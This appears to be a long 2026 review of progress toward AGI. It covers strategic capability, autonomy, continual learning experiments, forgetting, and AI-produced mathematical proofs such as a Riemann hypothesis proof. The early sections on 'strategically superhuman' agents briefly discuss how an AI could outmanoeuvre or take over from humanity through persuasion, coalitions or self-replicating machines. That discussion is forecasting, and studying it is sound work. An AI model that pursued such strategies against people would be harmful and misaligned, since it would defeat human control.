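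Ruthenis compares such a model to an enormous flowchart that lists what a generally intelligent being would do next after every possible series of observations. An infinite flowchart would behave exactly like an AGI, though it would work nothing like one inside. A finite one would only approximate an AGI, and the approximation would rapidly get worse as the flowchart shrank. He thinks a language model running on a computer the size of Jupiter could probably defeat humanity, but expects companies to run out of computing power long before a model becomes that dangerous.

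Morris and colleagues would call a good enough flowchart an AGI, because their definition ignores how a system works. So the disagreement is partly about a word, and Ruthenis accepts that governments and companies should mostly respond the same way whichever word they use. But his distinction affects forecasts. If language models only approximate general intelligence, the danger depends heavily on how much computing power companies can afford, whereas a much smaller model might be dangerous if language models actually have general intelligence.

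### Strategically superhuman agents

In *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a forum writer called benwr argues that people worried about losing control to AI should watch for "strategically superhuman" agents instead of AGI, meaning agents "better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action". The best chief executives, military officers and statesmen have the relevant skills, which include predicting what people and organisations will do, persuading them, forming coalitions, and planning years ahead while adjusting to events. According to benwr, AI won't threaten humanity's existence until agents at least match people at strategy, but it probably will soon after that.

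Such an agent could lack many human abilities. If it were bad at physically solving a Rubik's cube, it could pay or persuade someone to do it. The software-business agent could likewise hire an insurance broker.

One commenter objected that a clever agent on a laptop, with very little money, wouldn't threaten anyone. benwr replied that this agent wouldn't qualify, because the definition covers what an agent can achieve in its actual situation, including its resources. This makes the milestone more relevant to danger but harder to measure. A company could make an agent qualify by giving it a bank account and a staff, without changing the model.

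Other commenters pointed out that people will have AI advisers too, which raises the standard an agent has to beat. benwr agreed that people could in principle stay ahead this way, but wasn't counting on it, because AI agents could use many of the same aids.

Strategy might also be one of the last skills AI acquires, because its results, like those of the AI chief executive, take years to appear. In *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, Lee (2024) thinks strategy may lag behind engineering for this reason. He also suspects that engineering will be easier for AI because evolution put little pressure on people to be good at it. The human brain has enormous computing power, yet most people can't add 3,141,593 and 2,718,282 in their heads, since their ancestors never had to. Lee thinks people may be almost as inefficient at engineering as at arithmetic, without realising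 it.

Herd replied that people learn strategy mostly from other people's successes and failures, and an AI can read about those too. Lee partly agreed, but said that people tend to pass on surprising stories and ones that support their beliefs, so a reader already needs some judgement to learn the right lessons. He added that plenty of people know a lot of history without being wise.

Lee and benwr also disagree about whether an AI has to be good at strategy to be dangerous. Lee thinks an AI that could build self-replicating machines might take over the world with no more strategic skill than a chatbot. If so, people who waited for benwr's milestone would be warned too late. benwr allows that an AI could improve itself rapidly without becoming a great strategist, because it would have to learn about people mostly without dealing with them. Nesov's process could therefore be well under way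 before any agent was superhuman at strategy.

### Three possible orders of arrival

Nesov argues that agents become dependable before they become fully general. General capability could instead come first, or the two could arrive at about the same time.

If general capability comes first, then for years a model might match experts at nearly every kind of thinking but still need someone to tell it what to do next. Dwarkesh Patel gave one reason to expect this in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argued that a worker does a hundred things a day that require judgement and knowledge picked up on the job, and that these tasks change from day to day. He concluded that developers can't automate even one job by training a fixed set of skills into a model.

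Autonomy could also lag because developers choose to limit it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats the level of autonomy as a design decision. For instance, a hospital might keep a model as an adviser long after the model could have managed a ward.

AI could still improve quickly in a world of passive tools. In his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Eric Drexler described how developers could use AI to automate parts of AI research, add each advance to their tools, and use the better tools to make the next advance. This process improves the whole stock of technology, and no single agent has to try to make itself more intelligent.

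The prediction that AI systems would be passive tools has already failed if taken literally, because Codex and Claude Code can carry out hundreds of steps from one request. It could still be right about projects that last a year.

Herd expects general capability and autonomous competence to arrive close together. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, he compares an agent that can't form lasting memories to a person with severe amnesia. That person could do simple office tasks from written instructions, but even data entry has odd cases, and a supervisor who said "watch that these two fields aren't reversed" would have to repeat it the next day. Large projects are harder still, because their parts depend on one another and the worker has to remember which are finished. An agent without memory would also have to repeat the work of solving a problem it had already solved,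 and might not succeed the second time.

Herd thinks the ability to reflect matters too, partly because he expects these abilities to strengthen each other. If he is right, any agent that can work alone for a year will already have learning, memory and reflection, which are most of what full AGI adds. He also told Nesov that general problem-solving is so advantageous that progress towards it is inevitable. In that case, the stage of reliable but uninventive agents might be short.

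Herd hasn't always put autonomous competence before full AGI. In *Real AGI* he expected full AGI "very soon" after useful AI, but his five-year forecast a few months later put full AGI first. The statements are less inconsistent than they look, because an agent can be useful long before it can do most of a remote worker's job. He expects the gap to be short in either case.

A weakness of his argument is that long projects require some learning without requiring an agent to be able to learn everything. The software-business agent has to remember its customers' complaints and the faults in its own code, but it doesn't have to be able to master a new trade. Projects also differ in how much learning, memory and reflection they need.

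### A year of drug development

Suppose a company gives an agent a budget and a year to find a molecule that blocks a protein involved in kidney disease and is promising enough for safety tests in animals. The agent plans for ten weeks, then runs 20 two-week rounds. In each round it designs molecules, outside laboratories make and test them, and the agent uses the results to design the next set.

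| Task | Ability whose absence could stop the agent | What could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Make and test the molecules | Physical skill | The outside laboratories |
| Use each round's results in the next | Learning from experience | A database, notes and a prediction program retrained after each round |
| Notice that a laboratory's results are wrong | Metacognition | Routine control samples, or a person who reviews the data |
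| Work out why molecules that block the protein do nothing in living cells | New ideas | A specialist, if the problem is rare |
| Decide whether to abandon the main approach | Strategic judgement | The company's managers |

The agent needs to learn in all 20 rounds, so a person who did its learning for it would be running the programme. But much of this learning is narrow. A separate program could predict how well a new molecule will work, and the agent could retrain that program whenever results came in. This is a small version of Nesov's idea, since the agent uses a settled method to produce an ability it lacks. The agent could record much of the rest in notes, for example that one laboratory's measurements always come out slightly high. Notes might not be enough if the project turned to an area of biology that the model had never learned.

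An agent's lack of new ideas matters more when a project needs them often. Suppose each of the year's 20 rounds has a 5% chance of raising a problem that familiar methods can't solve. An agent with no help would get stuck in about 64% of these programmes (1 − 0.95²⁰). But it would meet only one such problem a year on average, and the company could hire a specialist for a week to deal with it. If the chance were 50% per round, the company would need the specialist about ten times a year, and the specialist would be doing much of the intellectual work.

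Strategic decisions are also rare enough that people could make them. The managers might have to decide whether to continue only two or three times, though they would have Lee's problem of not learning for years whether they had chosen well.

Metacognition is the hardest ability for people to supply, because the agent has to realise it needs help before it can ask. If the control samples failed to reveal a faulty test and the agent trusted it for six rounds, the company would lose 12 weeks, almost a quarter of the year. A person could check every round, but then the agent would no longer be working alone.

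Herd is right that a year of independent work takes some learning, memory and reflection. But an agent could have enough of each for medicinal chemistry and still be unable to learn marine insurance. Autonomous competence could come well before full AGI in a field with settled methods, provided that agents can tell when they are stuck. The two would probably arrive much closer together in a field that constantly needs new ideas.

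AI research involves both settled methods and new ideas. The drug company's agent can call a specialist when the settled methods fail, but in the last step of Nesov's argument, the AI has to find the new idea without a specialist's help.

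## Whether language-model systems can keep learning after training

The drug-development agent completed its year of work partly by retraining a separate prediction program after every round, but the language model that directed the work never changed. A human chemist would have become better at chemistry over the same year. People who doubt that language-model agents are close to full AGI cite this difference more than any other. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on this ability in the ten-domain test. Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" in June 2025, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later agreed, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer.

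The difference matters because much of an employee's value comes from what they learn on the job. AI agents have collectively worked through far more AI research than any one person, yet they are still not as good at running a whole research project as a capable person with years of practice.

An agent is a continual learner if it changes in lasting ways while people are using it. The change can be to the model's weights, its context, its outside memory, its scaffold or its tools, and it has to last only as long as it is useful. An agent that adds one line to a notes file counts. Most of the argument is about how well agents learn, which is a matter of degree and depends on how much they get from each experience and whether they keep the abilities they already had.

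### Six months with one employer

Suppose Marta runs a small architecture practice, and in January she takes on an AI assistant to handle her email, fee quotes and invoices. She rounds quotes to the nearest hundred and gives clients bad news by phone. She is stricter with some clients than with others, for reasons she has never put into words. In April she switches to a new invoicing system. A human assistant would have learned most of this by the end of June.

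The simplest method is to leave everything in the context window. The model has the exact wording of every email and correction, and it can pick up patterns that nobody pointed out. But if each working day adds 20,000 tokens, a million-token window fills up after 50 working days, in mid-March. Recall gets less accurate well before that, and every call costs more than the last. Once the window is full, the scaffold replaces its contents with a summary, which may leave out Marta's one remark in January about phoning with bad news.

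Notes last longer. The assistant can record that Marta rounds her quotes. It can also write a skill file, a set of instructions that the scaffold adds to the prompt for a certain kind of task. Marta can read these files, correct them and give them to a newer model. But the assistant has to notice that something matters and put it into words, so it will probably never write down her unexplained strictness.

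Agents also apply written rules to tasks where they don't belong. If Marta asks for a shorter quote for a hospital, the assistant may note that she likes short quotes and later cut details that a private client wanted. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes this problem in agents that repair programs, where a shared memory can put a rule learned from one kind of bug into prompts for unrelated kinds. Developers can test each new rule on earlier kinds of task, but agents will also apply it to kinds that haven't come up yet.

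With retrieval, the software stores the episodes themselves and searches them when needed. If a client disputes an invoice in June, the assistant can look up what Marta wrote during a dispute in February. But the assistant misses any episode the search fails to find, such as one with the same lesson in different words. Ten retrieved emails can't give it the feel for a client that a person gets from reading 500. Agents can combine retrieval with notes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an experimental feature in Codex that lets the model find requirements and test results in earlier messages even if its notes left them out. OpenAI planned to make the feature the default within weeks.

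The last method is to change the weights, for example by training the model every night on Marta's corrections. What it learns takes up no room in the context window and can include habits that nobody wrote down. By June the assistant might draft a firm letter to the right client without any instruction. But Marta can't read what it has learned or delete one bad habit. The training signal is also unclear, because she might send a draft unchanged because it was good or because she was busy. And training on her invoices could make the model worse at something unrelated, such as reading contracts in German. This last problem is a large part of why companies haven't widely adopted such training for their leading models.

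### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem researchers now call catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a neural network uses the same weights for many tasks. Training on a new task changes the weights to reduce the error on that task, even if the changes make the network worse at earlier ones.

A little mathematics shows when this does damage. Let g_new be the gradient for the new task, meaning the direction in weight space in which its error rises fastest, and let g_old be the gradient for an old task. A small training step of size η moves the weights by −η g_new. The error on the old task then changes by roughly

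change in old error ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

If the gradients for the old task (contracts) and the new task (invoices) point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and training on invoices also improves the model's performance on contracts. If the gradients are perpendicular, performance on contracts is unaffected. If they point in opposite directions, every training step that makes the model better at invoices makes it worse at contracts, and the training data contains no contracts to correct this.

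*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, sorts the classical remedies into four groups. Replay mixes old examples in with the new ones. Gradient-based methods adjust each training step to avoid harming performance on old tasks. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The remaining methods give each task its own weights or add new ones. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular technique that adds weights, trains a small extra set on top of a frozen model. Transformer compares LoRA to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but not for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

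These remedies tend to limit learning as well as forgetting. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) notes that forgetting grows with how far an update moves the model, and that LoRA moves it less. It also found that varied examples help a model use a new fact more than strict repetition does. Marta's assistant would learn more about rounding from 20 different quotes than from one quote repeated 20 times.

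People disagree about how serious forgetting still is. Transformer describes it as no less inevitable in modern language models than in the tiny networks of the 1980s, and mentions some evidence that larger models forget more. Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher, argued nearly the opposite in May 2026, in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* Developers train a language model in several stages on very different material, which would not work if each stage wiped out what the model had learned in the one before. Lampinen thinks size is one reason it works. In wider networks, the gradients for different tasks are sparser and closer to perpendicular, so the dot product above is small. Pretraining also reduces forgetting, especially in larger models. Even when a network seems to have forgotten a task, researchers can often recover it by retraining only the last layers.

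Lampinen's argument is convincing for the training that companies do before release, when they choose the data carefully and test the result. It is less reassuring for Marta's assistant, which would train every night on whatever was in her inbox.

Lampinen thinks the larger problem is that what a model has already learned doesn't help it enough in learning new things. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better afterwards. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, but they don't learn an entirely new field as efficiently as that experience would suggest. Lampinen leaves open whether combining notes, retrieval and occasional training would be enough, in which case the main obstacles are practical, such as cost, or whether AI needs a deeper change. A deeper change might be needed because AI has a sharp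 boundary between learning in context and learning in weights, whereas the brain's memory systems overlap across timescales. He also doubts that every goal requires continual learning, since models seem to have reached new insights in mathematics without it.

### How much agents gain from experience

An agent that does well after a month on the job may simply have been good on the first day. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate the two by running each system both with its accumulated experience and from a fresh start on every problem. They then calculate

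gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 from a fresh start and 55 with experience has a gain of 25%, because it gained 15 of the 60 points it was missing.

The benchmark has six tasks and, according to Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, 301 problems in total. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns a higher reward if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

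The largest gain was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window. With GPT-5.4, the full history gave a gain of 20.1%, while a notepad gave 7.8%. ACE, a memory system that maintains a written playbook, gave 8.6% at more than three times the cost of the full history. Mem0, which picks out memories automatically and retrieves the most relevant ones, gave 20.2% with the same model, though its total score was lower than the full history's. Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that keeping the history in context beats dedicated memory systems is therefore slightly too strong.

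Agents commonly failed by forming a wrong belief early and sticking to it despite feedback that their answers were wrong. A stronger model didn't necessarily help, since Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%. Companies have since released better models. The benchmark's sequences are only tens of problems long, and it left out methods that train the weights.

In November, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues included weight training in their tests of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B (*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, 2026). They gave it 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing bugs in one code library or repairing queries to one financial database. The agent made 16 attempts at each task before learning anything from that task. Only those attempts counted, so the scores reflect what it had learned from earlier tasks.

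| What the agent carried forward | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weight updates from reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Successful past attempts, kept in context | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Most of the improvement came from context. Adding reinforcement learning to the best context method gained only 2.2 points, little more than the measurement noise, although it also raised the average under the three other ways of managing context. A second method of updating the weights, which trained the model to match its own predictions made with hindsight, left it slightly worse than with no learning.

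With past attempts in its context, the agent stopped looking up documentation it had already seen, which saved time, but it also stopped checking its work. On the last database task of one run, it submitted all 16 attempts without running any test queries. Reinforcement learning restored much of the checking, probably because it rewarded correct answers.

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) provides the most recent evidence on the strongest models. It tests agents on 120 jobs, each with five linked assignments. The agents keep notes and skills while their weights stay fixed. In one job, an engineer maintains an old processor design, first listing the fixes it needs and later reusing that list to test security and write warnings for customers. To pass an assignment, an agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, 27 on average. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7% of assignments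 when it got feedback and one chance to revise. It passed the first assignment in 86% of jobs but completed all five in only 23%.

That drop could occur even if the agent was learning. An agent that fails one assignment never reaches the next, so the pass rate can only fall, and later assignments have longer checklists. The researchers didn't run the agents with their memories wiped between jobs, so it is unknown how much the retained notes helped. The same six models passed 28.2% of assignments on average in one scaffold and 16.8% in another. The surrounding software therefore matters, but the difference could come from something other than memory.

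Experience may also bring diminishing returns. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, tracked five models for up to 12 hours on 134 tasks and fitted a curve to each one's average score S after t hours:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time taken to reach half of it, and β sets how steep the curve is. Claude Opus 4.8 had a ceiling of 55% and reached half of that in 0.8 hours. The formula puts it at about 51% after 12 hours, so another day would add very little. If the same were true of office work, Marta's assistant would learn most of what it would ever learn about her in the first week or so. But extrapolating from 12 hours to six months is risky. Even the ceilings are partly guesswork, since GLM 5.1 has the highest one but had reached only about 38% after 12 hours, by the same formula.

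### When the world changes

Marta's new invoicing system poses a different problem because the assistant has to replace something it already knows. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compares eight ways of updating a small model, Qwen3-8B, under four patterns of change. Two methods rewrite the prompt. GEPA evolves the instructions, and ACE keeps its playbook. Four train the weights, including SDFT, which pulls the model towards its own earlier answers as it learns, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The other two, one of which is Cartridges, compress or absorb context.

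| Pattern of change | Test | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fields | Tool use, then finance, then biology | SDFT finished at or above its starting level in all three | GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it while learning biology |
| Changed facts | Four monthly copies of Wikipedia | GRPO learned some new facts without damaging the others | SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
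| Slow drift | Predicting share prices from annual reports, 2015 to 2020 | SDFT and Cartridges did best on future years | GRPO and GEPA got worse on future years |
| The agent's own actions | Chains of linked steps in a copy of Gmail | ACE raised success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5% | Every method was close to zero at ten steps |

SDFT did best with new fields but damaged facts that hadn't changed. It keeps the model close to its earlier answers, which seems to explain both results. It might help Marta's assistant learn to write quotes without forgetting how to send invoices, but then hinder it when she changed the invoicing system. GRPO also did only modestly well with changed facts, averaging 1.6 points above the baseline. GEPA learned more of the new facts but lost more of the old ones.

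The researchers conclude that rewriting prompts isn't enough in most of these situations. This seems to conflict with the November result, in which context helped far more than training. But GEPA and ACE replace past attempts with rewritten instructions, whereas Mirtaheri and colleagues kept the attempts and worked in one setting at a time. Continual Learning Bench also found that a full history usually beats a notepad. So when the work stays in one setting and the records fit in the context window, agents seem to do better with the records than with a summary. The July study used one small model with its reasoning mode turned off, and a larger model might write much better summaries.

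Forgetting can also help a learner. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) shows that old knowledge can give a learner a head start on a new task and then hold it back if it conflicts with that task. The paper derives a critical duration after which the learner would have done better to start afresh. As a simplified example, suppose Marta's assistant would make 20 mistakes learning the new invoicing system from nothing, but one mistake every two days indefinitely if it kept its old habits. Starting afresh would lead to fewer mistakes overall only if the assistant used the system for more than 40 days.

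### Whether context is enough

In February 2026 several commentators argued that context and notes could provide most of the learning that language-model systems need after training. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, said that coding agents had changed his mind. When he started a complex project, Claude Opus 4.6 would look through his earlier ones. It might find that a dataset had needed an unusual cleaning step two months before and include that step in the new plan. Ball saw this as on-the-job learning that required no breakthrough.

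The economist Samuel Hammond argued, like the commenter who answered Byrnes, that a transformer's stored intermediate results can act like updated weights. He called in-context learning "(almost) all you need", though he also expected developers to turn those stored results into small weight updates between sessions. Zvi Mowshowitz argued that because companies release a better model every few months, each new model would have to relearn anything a customer's old model had learned in its weights, but it could use the old model's notes right away.

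Others had expected a much longer wait. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought fixing the weaknesses of AI agents, including their lack of continual learning, would take about a decade. Patel's median date was 2032, but he set a high standard, which was an AI video editor that after six months understood his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would.

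Ball and Patel describe different kinds of learning. Ball's agent found a lesson that fits in one sentence, like Marta's rule about rounding. Patel wants an AI that also learns what Marta can't explain. Mowshowitz's point gives companies a good reason to prefer notes, but it doesn't show that notes can hold everything an employee learns.

The experiments support Ball's position for work within a single setting, where context produced most of the improvement. But even the best system in Continual Learning Bench closed only a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. None of the experiments tested whether an agent could learn a whole new field from its notes, which Steven Byrnes thinks is impossible.

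In a small survey of AI safety researchers published in June 2026, five of the seven who answered put the chance of widespread continual learners within three years below 50%, and three of those five put it below 30%. But four of six thought it more likely than not that the first transformative AIs would be continual learners. The survey defined transformative AI as AI able to do the tasks that make up most of the world's full-time jobs or account for more than half of the world's wages. The two results are compatible if such AI is more than three years away.

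The people who ran the survey called it low-effort, and six or seven answers can't represent a field. Estimates on each forecasting question spanned 70 percentage points. The wording also affected the answers. One respondent who gave 40% would have said 65% if working prototypes had counted, and some thought the definition excluded agents that write skills for themselves.

### Forecasts now due

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in December 2025 that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" during 2026. With only weeks of the year left, that looks wrong. The researchers who ran the October and November experiments still treat it as an open problem, and the best agents have a lot of room for improvement. If good notes count as a satisfying solution, agents had nearly met Douglas's standard when he set it. Mowshowitz had expected it to be clear within the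 year that skills and context were "plenty good enough". They are good enough for a lot of programming, but it isn't clear that they are for jobs like Marta's.

One product, Cursor's programming model Composer, does learn in its weights from everyday use. Cursor retrains it on users' sessions, sometimes every five hours. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading AI model would get new weights every day by early 2027. Composer already gets them more often, though it isn't the leading model. The training pools sessions from many users, so it can improve the model's programming without teaching it how a particular employer works.

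Google has tried changing the model's own design. Transformer describes Titans, in which a small memory module updates its weights when something surprising happens while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning goes further, with layers that change at different speeds. Its test model, HOPE, had at most 1.3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. Ali Behrouz, who led that work, doubted that it was enough for continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, thought it probably just made the model "forget a little bit less".

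Liu's own standard is that an AI should gather its training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and add what it learns without overwriting what it already knew. The software-business agent would have to do all of this in marine insurance. To learn from a rejected claim, for example, it would first have to recognise that it had misread the policy rather than made an arithmetic error.

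## Whether language-model systems can solve unfamiliar problems and find new ideas

An agent that masters marine insurance is learning what people already know. Full AGI should also solve problems that nobody prepared it for and come up with new ideas. Critics often say that language models can't do this because they only recombine what people have written. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's argument about copied and original ideas is a careful version of this claim.

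Solving unfamiliar problems and finding new ideas involves three abilities: adapting to an unfamiliar task, producing an idea that is new to everyone, and telling one's good ideas from one's bad ones, which Steven Byrnes calls discernment. A system could have one of these without the others. A chemist who has twenty new ideas a day but can't tell which to test will waste most of her laboratory's time. During 2026 AI systems improved greatly at unfamiliar puzzles and mathematical research, but there is much less evidence about their discernment.

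### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games with no written instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game behaves and plan its moves. In a hypothetical game of this type, the screen shows a blue square, a yellow bar and some grey tiles. Pressing a key moves the square and shortens the bar, which suggests the bar is fuel. Touching a tile turns it red. The player might guess that the level ends when every tile is red, and must test this before the fuel runs out.

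People can solve all the games. By the foundation's figures, the best AI model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

Astra got that score on the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. It scored 99.9% on a second harness, which preserves OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. AGI Society also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

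Both runs used the same model, so the 37-point difference came from the scaffold. Suppose the model concludes on move 10 that the yellow bar is fuel. If the scaffold passes on only the screens and the moves, the model has to work this out again on move 11, and it may reach a different conclusion. The standard score therefore measures how well the model adapts to a new game without its earlier reasoning. That score is better for comparing models from different companies, but the higher score is a better guide to what an agent built on Astra can do, since a developer who wants a capable agent has no reason to discard the model's reasoning.

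Both scores count against Thane Ruthenis's picture of a model's skills as scattered points, since models went from almost total failure to near-perfect scores on newly invented games in six months. However, the scores would count fully against it only if the models had not been trained on similar games. Developers knew about ARC-AGI-3 from March and could have done such training, and the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from it.

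The results from these games are strong evidence against the claim that models fail as soon as a task looks new. But a player can win the games by combining familiar notions, such as fuel and matching colours, so a model could get these results without forming a new concept. The results also don't show that a model could pass Byrnes's linear algebra test, because a small game doesn't have ten levels of ideas that each depend on the one below.

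### From known answers to open problems

Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where a program can check the answers. The best score in July 2025 was about 5%. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the test, corrected many faulty problems between the two scores, so the tests weren't exactly the same, but the corrections can't explain much of the difference. However, somebody already knew the answer to each problem, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can discover anything.

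Solving problems that nobody has solved before is better evidence. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* traces the recent run of results to May 2026, when an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. Hours earlier, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had made on the problem. They were building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. People therefore already had a promising approach, and outsiders cannot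 easily tell how independently OpenAI's model found its own.

A month later OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Understanding AI reported 706 separate results, while Quanta Magazine reported 377. Most of those 377 came from a single prompt, according to Quanta's reporting as summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). If so, people chose the problems but contributed little to the solutions.

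### What a computer check can establish

Mathematicians couldn't have read hundreds of new proofs in a few weeks, so they relied heavily on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean's small core, called the kernel, confirms that each step follows from basic logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to occur in the others. Since Lean applies exact rules and a language model works with probabilities, Gary Marcus could reasonably call the pair an example of the neurosymbolic AI he recommends.

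In November Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any Lean proof from an AI:

1. Does the formal statement match the mathematical claim?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Software can help answer the last three, but someone has to understand the mathematics to answer the first. If a file defined "prime number" wrongly, Lean could verify a valid proof that wasn't about prime numbers.

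Buzzard noted on 12 November that nobody had yet run the tests for the last two questions on many of OpenAI's October results. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, describes running consistency checks on all the Lean proofs in the release, though he doesn't claim to have understood any of them. Mathematicians have confirmed some results more thoroughly. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several that others have since formalised independently or used in new proofs, such as one about class numbers. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. By late November, perhaps nobody outside OpenAI had closely examined some of the claims in the release.

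The status of the Navier–Stokes result is less clear. OpenAI supplied a written proof and a Lean proof, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in October that the two don't correspond. An AI translating an argument into Lean can end up proving the theorem in a different way. The Lean proof may still be sound, but it doesn't show that the written argument is. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result of their own. The mathematician Terence Tao described their Navier–Stokes proof as readable but incomplete.

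### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge made a much bigger announcement the same day, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, and in particular about the inputs for which the function equals zero. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. Their position controls how far the number of primes can stray from the standard estimate. If no zero has a real part above θ, then for primes up to x,

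error in the estimate ≲ x^θ

leaving out factors that grow more slowly. Nobody had proved this for any θ below 1 until OpenAI's October release, which included a proof for 11/12, a result of the kind known as "quasi-Riemann". Below 10²⁴ there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes. With θ at 11/12, the estimate could be wrong by something like 10²², so the bound says very little about numbers of this size. With θ at 1/2, the error shrinks to something like 10¹².

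Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code that he had produced with Claude, without an ordinary paper. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a joint statement from the next day, in which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified "that both the statement and the proof" are correct. They ran several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. Buzzard's question about matching statements was much easier to answer than usual because Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis. The checkers only had to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was the same as that statement.

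Other people have since shortened the proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and collaborators rewrote it in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and that the rewrite also passed independent checks. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hasn't decided whether to pay. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the prize rules date from before AI, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

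### What Alpöge contributed

The best account of who did what is Alpöge's own four-page note, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Alpöge says he had Claude try to combine two quite different ideas that worked on a simplified version of the problem. He says he then found the part of the real problem that resembled the simplified version, and that from there Claude "far outpaced" him.

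He was impressed, for example, by Claude's idea for adapting an argument by the mathematician Stepanov to whole numbers. Stepanov had found a way to prove a related theorem in a setting where polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over numbers up to X, it proposed a chain of length √X, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand lifts.

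Alpöge's account may be generous to Claude, since he works for Anthropic, which makes it. Outsiders give him more of the credit. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role in choosing which ideas Claude explored. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes Strogatz comparing Alpöge to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Quanta contrasted Alpöge's long, expert guidance of Claude with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results.

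Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with one of those results, which also drew on Stepanov's method, and ends about six weeks later. The proof therefore had at least three sources: a century and a half of human number theory, a recent idea from another company's model, and whatever Alpöge and Claude added.

### Whether the ideas are new

Mathematicians who studied OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof recognised a lot in it. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told the Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*) that it combined things people had toyed with but never managed to put together. On a first look, he thought the full Riemann proof used "completely different ingredients". His Oxford colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to say how much of that proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques. Buzzard, who helped to verify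 the result, said mathematicians knew the proof was correct but didn't know what the proof was.

Early evidence is mixed on whether the proof recombines known ideas or contains a new one. Tao's first impression was that it draws on much of the Langlands program, a broad set of links between number theory and other fields, and another mathematician said it drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. That sounds like recombination on a very large scale. But if Alpöge's description is fair, the chain of theta lifts is also a new way to do something that mathematicians had no method for.

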